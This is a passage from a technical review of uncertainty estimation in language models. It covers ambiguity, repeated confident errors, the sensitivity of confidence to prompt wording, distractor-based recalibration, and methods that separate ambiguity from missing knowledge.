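| Average of all 16 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Every method did worse on average in all three of the harder settings. The AUROC of verbalized confidence fell the most when questions had several valid answers. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.92 on questions with one right answer and 0.63 on questions with several. Both figures are imprecise because GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the first kind of question and 44 on the second, but the difference is large.

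Output variability raises uncertainty scores, while ambiguity lowers them. If a model knows $N$ equally good answers and divides its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of $1/N$ and an uncertainty of $\ln N$. A model that can name four desert animals gives each one 25%, as does a model guessing among four options. Repeated samples also disagree in both cases, so methods that combine token probabilities with agreement between samples have both problems.

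The models usually settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answered consistently, so their answers had lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear questions. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two asked for it on 0.7% and 3.5% of ambiguous questions.

The prompt probably contributed to those low rates, because it required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The ambiguous versions were also mostly of one kind, with a vague phrase in place of a specific name, as in "When was that building constructed?" The question about Georgia, by contrast, looks complete and has two well-known answers. A model might divide its answers between Tbilisi and Atlanta more readily than among thousands of buildings.

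It is hard to choose a single uncertainty threshold above which a system should ask the user for clarification. Lowering the threshold would catch more ambiguous questions, but it would also interrupt more users whose requests are clear but have many correct answers, such as a request to name any desert animal. Raising it would interrupt fewer of these users but miss more ambiguous questions.

Contrary to the average result, 4 of the 16 methods for Llama 3.1 8B and 7 for Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly better with several valid answers than with one. The suggested explanation is that these smaller models often know only one of the valid answers and repeat it. The methods' performance fell most for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, which fits the trend Tomov and colleagues found across sizes of Gemma.

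A smaller test covered two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, with five methods that need only text. All five did worse for both models once other sources of uncertainty were added to missing knowledge, but by different amounts. For GPT-5.4, with all three versions mixed, the ratio for verbalized confidence fell only from 0.63 to 0.54, while the ratio for a measure of how much the sampled answers differed in meaning fell from 0.75 to 0.39. Newer models may therefore state doubts that their sampled answers do not show, although GPT-5.6 stated its doubts less accurately than GPT-5.4.

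### Agreement and repeated errors

Even when a question is clear and has one right answer, agreement among a model's answers can mislead, because the model may repeat the same mistake. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that this flaw affects the whole approach of estimating uncertainty from agreement, which they describe as a form of clustering. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without being given the correct groups. They can measure how tight and well separated the groups are, but not whether the groups are meaningful.

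Semantic entropy explicitly clusters answers by meaning. Other methods do so less visibly. One family builds a network with strong links between similar answers, then uses it to estimate how many separate meanings there are. Both approaches put ten identical wrong answers in a single group.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. They plotted the internal states of Qwen 2.5 32B and found that answers with high and low P(True) formed separate groups. This part of the argument is less convincing because the model computes P(True) from its internal state, so answers with very different values should come from different states even if P(True) doesn't predict which answers are correct.

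Methods for measuring a model's uncertainty can disagree about which questions are doubtful. From a set of science questions, one study took the 10% that each method rated most uncertain and measured how much these lists overlapped. The overlap figures imply that two methods shared between 15% and 37% of their listed questions, compared with 10% for random lists. The methods therefore cannot all be measuring the same property well, though the overlap does not show which of them is right.

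One objection is that uncertainty scores are meant to describe a model's beliefs, so a score that shows high confidence in a false belief is working correctly. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction but reply that such a score does not protect anyone who relies on the answer. The two positions are compatible, because a score can describe the model's answers accurately and still be a poor guide to whether they are true.

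Chen and colleagues argue that average measures such as AUROC mostly reflect easy cases and can hide the most dangerous errors, which a model repeats with confidence. This is their answer to another objection, that agreement predicts correctness well in practice. They propose measuring the share of wrong answers that a method flags while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of right ones. This test is useful for dangerous applications, but it needs thousands of right answers to be reliable.

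Their claim that current methods are "fundamentally blind to factual reality" goes too far. The theorem about low-entropy answers shows that consistency is evidence of correctness when each question has one right answer and the model's average loss is low. Those conditions seem to hold well enough on TriviaQA for semantic entropy to be useful. Agreement between answers can be good evidence on questions where someone has checked how it relates to correctness, though it is not a test of truth by itself.

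### Four patterns of error

Two measurements together might reveal what one cannot. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether repeated samples agree and whether their tokens have high probability. This gives four patterns, whose initials spell "DECK". The paper also shows which methods should detect each pattern, including a "judge", a second language model that rates the answer.

| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
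|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: agreement and judge | Entrenched: judge only |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: all three | Knotted: token probability and judge |

Neither of the two measurements can detect an entrenched error, which the model gives every time with high probability. A judge might detect it, but only by using knowledge that the model's answers do not contain, and a judge trained on similar data may make the same error.

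Chauhan tested 15 scores on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different kinds of question often produced the same pattern. GPT-4o's responses were both confident and consistent for 72% of questions that have no answer, 65% of questions designed to mislead, and 67% of questions about well-known subjects. These shares include correct responses, and many answers about well-known subjects were probably right. A confident, consistent response could therefore be an invention, a misconception or a fact that the model knows.

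Missing knowledge did not produce a single pattern either. Chauhan expected questions about little-known subjects to produce confabulation, in which answers vary and have low probability. This was the most common result, but it accounted for only 38% of such questions with GPT-4o, while 30% received confident, consistent answers. The suggested reason for the confident answers is that the questions follow fixed templates, so a model asked for an obscure person's occupation may repeat a common answer such as "politician".

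The scores did worst on 500 questions from SelfAware, a dataset of questions that no one can answer. The models invented answers to 88% to 93% of them. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.68 on TriviaQA to 0.33. No weighted combination of the scores did much better than chance. Chauhan calls this a "universal blind spot" and says that methods based on a model's output must fail on such questions by construction.

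The evidence for the pattern behind this failure is weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini, because the agreement score Chauhan used for them gave the same value on every SelfAware question and so could not show whether their samples agreed. Only the result for Llama, with 62% of responses in the confident and consistent cell, reflects measurements of both confidence and consistency. The low AUROC may also have a simpler cause. The right response to these questions is to decline, and a model that declines every time is as consistent as one that repeats the same invented answer, so even a perfect measure of consistency would not separate the two.

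### Information lost before the answer

Part of the problem is that the model computes its answer distribution last. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) describes four places where a method can look for uncertainty: the updates written by the network's components, the internal state they add up to, the token probabilities determined by that state, and the resulting distribution over meanings. Each can be calculated from the one before it, but the earlier one can't always be recovered from the later one. For example, adding up the updates removes the record of what each component contributed, and grouping answers by meaning removes their wording. Two different internal states can therefore lead to the same answer distribution.

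In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question. Semantic entropy was therefore low, but the model's internal state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is one example from a very small model, and information inside a network may be hard to extract. Chauhan trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3 8B, using TriviaQA, to predict whether an answer was correct. On SelfAware, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.43 at the last layer, no better than chance, and 0.63 at the eighth of 32 layers.

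## How rewording a question changes confidence but not correctness

Repeated samples from one prompt show how much a model's answers vary, but not whether its confidence depends on the prompt's wording. To test that, researchers reword the prompt, try to keep its meaning, and compare the confidence scores. If the model gives the same answer with different confidence, the difference can't come from the answer's correctness.

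Suppose someone asks a model twice, in different words, when Jasper Johns commissioned the splash piece from Richard Serra. The correct year is 1969. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Correctness stays | Correctness changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence stays** | 1961 at 75%, then 1961 at 75% | 1961 at 75%, then 1969 at 75% |
| **Confidence changes** | 1961 at 75%, then 1961 at 40% | 1961 at 75%, then 1969 at 90% |

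Only the lower left cell shows confidence changing while the answer stays the same. If the answer also changes, the second confidence score is for a different answer and may be higher or lower for good reason. This is true even when the model replaces one wrong year with another, so the cleanest experiments hold the answer fixed.

Much of the research on wording is about how it changes answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which switching a prompt from capitals to lowercase, or changing the spaces between its parts, led to very different responses. We can learn little from those experiments about how wording affects confidence when the answer stays the same.

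### Asking for confidence in other words

Meyer and colleagues kept the answers that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had given to 99 trivia questions and used two new prompts to ask again for confidence in those answers. The original prompt had asked for P(True) in a second call. One new prompt asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which the researchers subtracted from 1.

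| Model | New request | Mean change in confidence | Answers that moved by at least 0.2 | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability correct | 0.084 | 9 of 99 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability incorrect | 0.043 | 4 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability correct | 0.053 | 6 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability incorrect | 0.066 | 7 of 99 | 6 of 99 |

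If a program shows users every answer with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to a person, the new wording alone would redirect 4 to 9 of the 99 answers.

Rewording the prompt did not consistently improve or worsen how well the models' confidence ranked their answers. DeepSeek's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.94 when the prompt asked for the probability of being correct, while Sonnet's fell from 0.96 to 0.93 and 0.91 with the two new prompts. Both models made so few errors that these differences could be due to chance. Meyer and colleagues don't report how much the scores change when the same prompt is repeated. They ran DeepSeek's self-evaluations at temperature zero, which should keep this variation small, but they ran Sonnet at its provider's default setting, so some of its changes may be random.

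The timing of the request affected DeepSeek's stated confidence more than its wording did. When the model gave its confidence together with the answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, so its mean confidence was within 3 points of its 91% accuracy. When the researchers asked for confidence in a second call, mean confidence in the same answers was 78%.

A study of web search offers contrary evidence. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for confidence scores between 0 and 1 on 100 factual questions, using two wordings. One told the model to rate its confidence, and the other told it to accompany its answer with a confidence score. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Sonnet without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with it. Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable.

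The scores are stable in the sense that questions with high scores under one instruction tend to have high scores under the other. But the correlation would be 1 even if the second instruction had lowered every score by 20 points. Individual scores can also change when the correlation is high. If each set of scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.85 means that the two scores for a question differ by about 0.09 on average. That is about the size of the largest mean change Meyer and colleagues found, so the two studies don't conflict.

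### Reading the same answer in a different context

Token probabilities depend on the text before the answer, so they can change even if nobody asks the model about its confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect across 20 combinations of five open chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and four question sets. Each model first wrote an answer and a stated probability. Kim and Kang then held the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and calculated the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after different prompts.

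| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| The question and the word "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.57 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.55 |
| A request for a short guess, with "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.72 |
| A request for a guess and its probability, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.76 |

The mean token probability rose from 0.15 with the prompt in the first row to 0.73 with the prompt in the last. Average ECE hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308), but the direction of the miscalibration reversed. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the full request. A researcher could call the same models underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on the prompt.

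The size of this change overstates the effect of wording, because the two prompts ask for different kinds of reply. A chat model usually answers a bare question with a full sentence, so it is unlikely to begin with a one-word answer, even if it has learned the fact well. The two prompts that both request a short guess come closer to differing only in wording. Kim and Kang measured how much each change of prompt shifted the difference between token probability and stated confidence. Switching between the two requests for a guess shifted it by 0.11 in ECE and 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 0.29 and 0.19 for switching between the bare question and the full request. The first switch never reliably changed which of the two measures did better, while the second did so in 8 of the 20 combinations.

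The larger shift also appeared in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in the base versions of the five original models, which fits the evidence that post-training makes token probabilities depend more on the format of the prompt.

In another test, Kim and Kang supplied an answer and the models wrote only a probability for it. Many questions in TriviaQA list several accepted spellings of the right answer. The models gave the main spelling 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. The difference was close to zero where the two spellings were identical, so the form of the answer caused the change. The main spelling matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time, against 18% for the alternative, so the models may have favoured it because it was familiar.

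By comparison, a right answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. The averages don't cover exactly the same questions, but they suggest that the spelling of an answer can affect stated confidence as much as its correctness does. Giving a model its own answer again changed its confidence by at most 0.022 on average in any combination, so random noise explains little of the spelling effect.

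### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence measures on eleven models and four collections of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and gave the models ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They then compared confidence only among the versions that produced an answer with the same meaning as the default one. Their robustness score is

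$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} SD_i,$$

where $SD_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidence scores for question $i$ across those versions. A score of 1 means that wording made no difference.

Stability and sensitivity concern different answers to a single prompt. The researchers sampled ten answers per question. Stability is calculated like robustness, but from the confidence in differently worded answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. If eight answers are "Paris" with 90% confidence and two are "Lyon" with 70%, sensitivity is 0.2. If all ten have 90% confidence, sensitivity is 0.

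The table shows averages over the models for SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. The question-only classifier predicts whether the model will be right, using the model's internal state before it produces an answer.

| Measure | ECE, SciQ and PopQA | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08, 0.39 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
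| P(True) | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Question-only classifier | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Across all ten measures, robustness on these two sets ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear against the claim that rewording changes confidence, because the scale makes moderate changes look small. For example, two confidence scores that differ by 0.08 have a standard deviation of only 0.04. The changes that Meyer and colleagues measured correspond to a robustness of 0.96 to 0.98 on this scale, so both studies found effects of similar size. Such changes can still cause a program with a fixed confidence threshold to treat several answers in a hundred differently.

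A confidence measure can also be robust because it does not depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator whose confidence was based only on the difficulty of the question, so every answer to a question got the same confidence. Its ECE was 0.01, its AUROC 0.83 and its stability a perfect 1, but its sensitivity was 0. Verbalized confidence came close to this pattern. It hardly varied when the instruction changed or when the model gave an answer with a different meaning.

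The results for PopQA suggest that wording is not the main reason for overconfidence on obscure facts. The ECE of verbalized confidence was four times as high on PopQA as on SciQ, but the confidence was almost equally robust to reworded instructions. On PopQA, the models' stated confidence was badly calibrated but changed little across instructions. Still, the comparison leaves out wordings that changed the answer, and confidence may be most fragile on the questions where that happened. It also covers only reworded instructions, so rewording the questions themselves might have a larger effect.

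### Adding warnings to medical questions

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, first without a warning about uncertainty and then with three increasingly strong ones. The strongest warning stated that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The questions, options and correct answers stayed the same.

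| Model | Accuracy, no warning → strongest | Mean confidence | Wrong with more than 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

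No warning changed accuracy by more than 2.4 points, and the strongest warning lowered mean confidence by only 1 to 4 points. Opposite changes on individual questions could have cancelled out in these averages, but the study does not report changes for each question.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the small drop in confidence as a failure to recognize uncertainty. This is debatable because the warnings were generic and the questions weren't missing any information. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so a larger drop would have made its calibration worse. Lower confidence would have improved calibration for the four overconfident models, but only because their confidence was too high before the warning. For GPT-4o mini, even a drop of 4 points coincided with a fall in confident errors from 25% to 16% of all questions. A small change in mean confidence can have a large effect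 on confident errors if many scores are near the threshold.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that option as right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 19%, while its mean confidence fell only from 81% to 69%. This edit changes the right answer, so it is not a rewording. The new option is also somewhat misleading, since the question still contains all the information needed to answer it and only the correct option is missing.

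### What a change in confidence implies

These experiments suggest an argument that confidence measures something besides the reasons for doubt:

1. Rewording a prompt leaves the question the same, so it can't make the question more or less ambiguous.
2. It leaves the model's weights the same, so it can't add or remove stored knowledge.
3. The answer also stays the same, and so does its correctness.
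4. The model's confidence in the answer nevertheless changes.

If all four premises hold, the change in confidence reflects neither ambiguity nor missing knowledge, and must come from the wording itself.

Rewording a question can make it less ambiguous. Changing "litres" to "liters" in "How many litres are in a gallon?" suggests that the writer is American, which makes 3.79 more likely to be the right answer, so it is reasonable for a model's confidence in 3.79 to rise. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording only the instructions, and Meyer and colleagues by rewording only the request for confidence. The assumption that rewording leaves ambiguity unchanged is therefore much safer for their experiments than for paraphrased questions.

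Even with fixed weights, a model's access to what it has learned may depend on the wording of the question. For example, it may be able to name the capital of France when asked in English but not in Scots. A better prompt could also help the model judge an answer that is already fixed. Changes in AUROC provide some evidence about this, because new wording that only shifts the confidence scores up or down shouldn't improve how they rank right and wrong answers. In Kim and Kang's experiment, replacing the bare question with the full request improved the ranking in all 20 combinations. So some of the change in confidence made the scores more informative, whether because the model had better access to its knowledge or because the format of the reply no longer distorted the scores.

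A model can give the same answer different confidence scores under two wordings and still be well calibrated under both. Suppose that under one wording it gives 90% confidence to half of its answers and 50% to the other half, and is right at those rates. Under another wording it gives the same answers, all with 70% confidence, and 70% of them are right. Both sets of scores are calibrated, although each answer's confidence differs by 20 points and the constant 70% is less informative.

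A model's confidence depends on the prompt as well as the question. New wording can therefore act as a distribution shift from the data used to fit confidence, even if the questions come from the same source. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another. If the bank's developers rewrite their assistant's instructions, they should rerun its thousand answered questions before trusting the old percentages.

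### Averaging over rewordings

If part of the variation in confidence is noise from the wording, averaging over several wordings should remove some of it. The gain is easy to calculate when the answer is fixed. Let $c_w$ be the confidence under wording $w$, $\bar c$ the average over $n$ wordings, and $y$ either 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_w (c_w-y)^2}_{\text{average Brier score of single wordings}}=\underbrace{(\bar c-y)^2}_{\text{Brier score of the average}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_w(c_w-\bar c)^2}_{\text{variance across wordings}}.$$

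Averaging a model's confidence across wordings lowers the expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exactly the variance of the confidence across those wordings. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% confidence under one wording and 70% under another, the two Brier scores average 0.65, while the average confidence of 80% has a Brier score of 0.64.

The formula also shows that averaging across wordings helps little when every wording produces the same overconfidence. For P(True) on PopQA, the average standard deviation across instructions was 0.07. If the spread was similar for most questions, averaging would reduce the Brier score of 0.32 by about 0.005.

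Cox and colleagues obtained larger gains by letting the answer vary too. They generated paraphrases of each question, such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" for "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", and sampled answers to each. They then measured uncertainty as the total variance of the answers' embeddings. This includes disagreement that may not appear under a single wording, since a model that always gives the same name in reply to one paraphrase may give another name in reply to the next.

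The table compares two ways of using twelve samples per question, on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The results are AUROC scores, which measure only ranking, although Cox and colleagues describe them as calibration.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
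| Llama 2 7B, chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

With six samples, paraphrasing raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.790 to 0.849 on TriviaQA and from 0.668 to 0.696 on Natural Questions. Six samples spread over six paraphrases did slightly better than twelve samples from one. Adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message also helped, but less than paraphrasing. Raising the temperature improved AUROC too but, unlike paraphrasing, lowered accuracy.

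The base model hardly benefited, and its ranking was already better than the chat model's. This suggests that post-training makes answers depend more on wording. Cox and colleagues support this by measuring the share of total variance that lies between paraphrases. With two paraphrases and six samples each, they would expect a share of about 17% if wording made no difference. On TriviaQA, it was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model.

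The comparison of shares is less reliable than the AUROC results. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a small constant, which gives a share of 50% to any question whose answers are all identical. A chat model that gives identical answers more often can therefore appear more sensitive to wording.

Averaging fails when a model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. It can also mislead when the paraphrases differ in meaning. If one version of the gallon question suggests an American writer and another a British one, the answers should differ, and that difference should not be counted as uncertainty. The study's three models are old by current standards, and the method still needs testing on newer ones, particularly those that reason before they answer.

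### Using distractors to lower confidence

A harsher test adds misleading hints and checks whether the model keeps its answer. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) develops this idea for tasks with a fixed list of labels, such as deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It generates hints for each label the model did not choose. A hint may be a claim that the label is correct ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), a question about it ("Do you think the answer could be ...?") or a misleading sentence inserted into the text itself.

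The method summarizes the responses to $k$ hints in two numbers. Prediction instability $\mu$ is the sum of the model's confidence in the answers that changed, divided by $k$. Confidence instability $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the original confidence $p$ and the average confidence after the hints. They determine a reliability score and a corrected confidence:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}}=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}.$$

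Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant, such as $10^{-10}$, and $\lambda$ is the raw score rescaled to a range of 0 to 10. The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize the Brier score on 200 questions with known answers.

Suppose a model answers "contradiction" with 95% confidence. If it keeps that answer after each of two hints, with 93% and 91% confidence, then $\mu=0$, $\delta=0.03$ and the raw score is 33. If instead one hint changes the answer to "neutral" at 80% and the other leaves it as "contradiction" at 90%, then $\mu=0.4$, $\delta=0.10$ and the raw score is 6, so the method lowers the model's confidence more than in the first case.

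Jawad and Caragea found that accuracy was often above 80% or 90% when hints rarely changed the model's answer, and fell sharply as changes became more common. One reason may be that the hints cover every label the model did not choose. Whenever the original answer is wrong, one of the "misleading" hints gives the right answer, and the model may recognize it. Changing the answer is then both sensible and a sign that the original was wrong.

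The next table gives average ECE before and after the correction, with hints that assert a label. Each average covers three to seven datasets.

| Model | Token probability | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.152 → 0.044 | 0.180 → 0.100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.263 → 0.038 | 0.148 → 0.070 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.206 → 0.036 | 0.119 → 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 → 0.043 | 0.127 → 0.130 |

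Some of the improvement in token probabilities would occur with any method that lowers confidence after seeing labelled examples. Temperature scaling reduced Llama's ECE to 0.074, about three quarters of CaliDist's reduction. It reduced Qwen's only to 0.241, which is surprisingly poor for a correction fitted on the same kind of question. AUROC gives better evidence that the hints themselves contribute, because a uniform reduction in confidence would leave it unchanged. On four datasets, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78.

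CaliDist did not help with the confidence that GPT-4o mini and Gemini stated in words. It can't correct underconfidence, because its scaling factor is always below 1. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, the ECE of Gemini's stated confidence was 0.226 both before and after the correction. Gemini's other scores imply that it was about 90% accurate on this task, so overconfidence can explain at most about 0.10 of the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence.

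The reliability score's formula may cause another problem. If both hints change the answer and the model states 95% each time, as it did originally, then $\mu=0.95$ but $\delta=0$. Taken literally, the formula divides 0.05 by $10^{-10}$ and gives this answer a raw score of 500 million, far above the 33 for the answer that stayed the same under both hints. This is especially likely with stated confidence because models often repeat the same round number.

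When there are few labels, the method needs fewer runs of the model than drawing many samples. A task with three labels needs three runs and a task with ten needs ten, compared with the fifteen that Jawad and Caragea used for measures of agreement. The method also requires labelled examples, although parameters fitted on easier tasks still improved on the uncorrected scores when the researchers applied them to harder ones.

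Hints can't reveal an error if the model sticks to its wrong answer despite them. When a hint does change the answer, the model may have lacked the relevant fact, or the text may support two readings. CaliDist lowers confidence in both cases, but it does not show whether to look something up or ask the user what they meant.

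## Methods for telling the sources apart

A model's answers to one question are usually not enough to determine why it is uncertain, so methods for separating the sources use additional information. They compare answers to clarified versions of the question, bring in other models, collect several independent labels for each case, or have a second model interpret the answers. Each method relies on an assumption about what the added information means, and fails to separate the sources where that assumption is false.

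### Answers to clarified questions

If a question is ambiguous, clarifying it in different ways should lead to different answers. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to measure ambiguity. One language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "Georgia refers to the country" and "Georgia refers to the US state", and the model under test answers each clarified version ten times. The method groups answers with the same meaning and splits the entropy of the pooled answers into two parts. The first is the ambiguity term $I(Y;C\mid x)$, also used by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, which measures how much the answers differ between clarifications. The second is the average entropy of the answers within a single clarification.

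Suppose the two readings of "What is the capital of Georgia?" are equally likely. Each of the three models in the table gives Tbilisi and Atlanta equally often when its answers are pooled.

| Tbilisi/Atlanta, if the country is meant | Tbilisi/Atlanta, if the state is meant | Total | Ambiguity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
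| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, each reading has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so disagreement between the readings accounts for the other 0.37 (figures are rounded). Asking the user which Georgia they mean would remove the 0.37 nats but leave the 0.33, because the model is not quite sure of either capital.

This decomposition has the same form as the one for ensembles of models, but the labels are reversed. If the 90/10 and 10/90 splits had come from two models instead of two readings, the usual analysis would call the disagreement of 0.37 missing knowledge and the remaining 0.33 aleatoric. The label depends on what the researchers varied, because disagreement between models answering the same question suggests that some of them lack knowledge, while disagreement between readings given to the same model suggests that the question was unclear.

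Hou and colleagues interpret the remainder as missing knowledge by assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. "Name a city in Italy" violates this assumption, so the method would count variation between correct answers such as "Rome" and "Milan" as missing knowledge. The remainder can also be too small, since it is zero for a model that repeats one wrong answer under every reading. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and focus on the ambiguity term.

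They tested that term on 200 AmbigQA questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear, with GPT-3.5 answering. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. The AUROC was 0.67 with clarifications from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.90 with the dataset's own. Most of the weakness therefore comes from failing to find the possible readings, some of which become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities, the AUROC was 0.81 with model-written clarifications and 0.97 with the dataset's own.

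Total entropy also predicted errors somewhat better than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.64 on Natural Questions. But the main experiments did not separately test the remainder, which is total entropy minus the ambiguity score. The remainder may not measure missing knowledge even if the ambiguity score detects ambiguity well and total entropy predicts errors well.

### Similarity between answers

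Grouping answers by meaning requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers match. This is awkward for pairs such as "1998" and "1 October 1998", or "extremely high" and "somewhat high". Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarifications but replace the groups with degrees of similarity. They calculate the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and arrange the results in a matrix $K$. For $n$ answers, the von Neumann entropy is

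$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

Two answers with similarity $s$ have eigenvalues $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated and 0 if they are identical, the same as with grouping. With a similarity of 0.8, the entropy is 0.33, whereas grouping would give either 0 or 0.69. The ambiguity term is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy within each clarification.

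The table gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguity, with GPT-4o writing the clarifications for both methods that use them.

| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Spectral uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

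Spectral uncertainty was much better on the obvious ambiguities of AmbigInst. On AmbigQA, it was better with Phi-4 but about the same with Llama 4 Maverick. Clarification ensembling also did worse on AmbigQA here than in the original study, although the models and the sample of 200 questions differed.

The method can require a hundred answers per question, ten for each of up to ten clarifications. It will also underestimate disagreement if the embeddings place "He commissioned it in 1961" close to "He commissioned it in 1969". The decomposition follows the same logic as before, so harmless variety in the answers still counts as missing knowledge. Walha and colleagues evaluated the ambiguity term and the total, but again not the part attributed to the model's limits.

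### Changing the question without interpreting it

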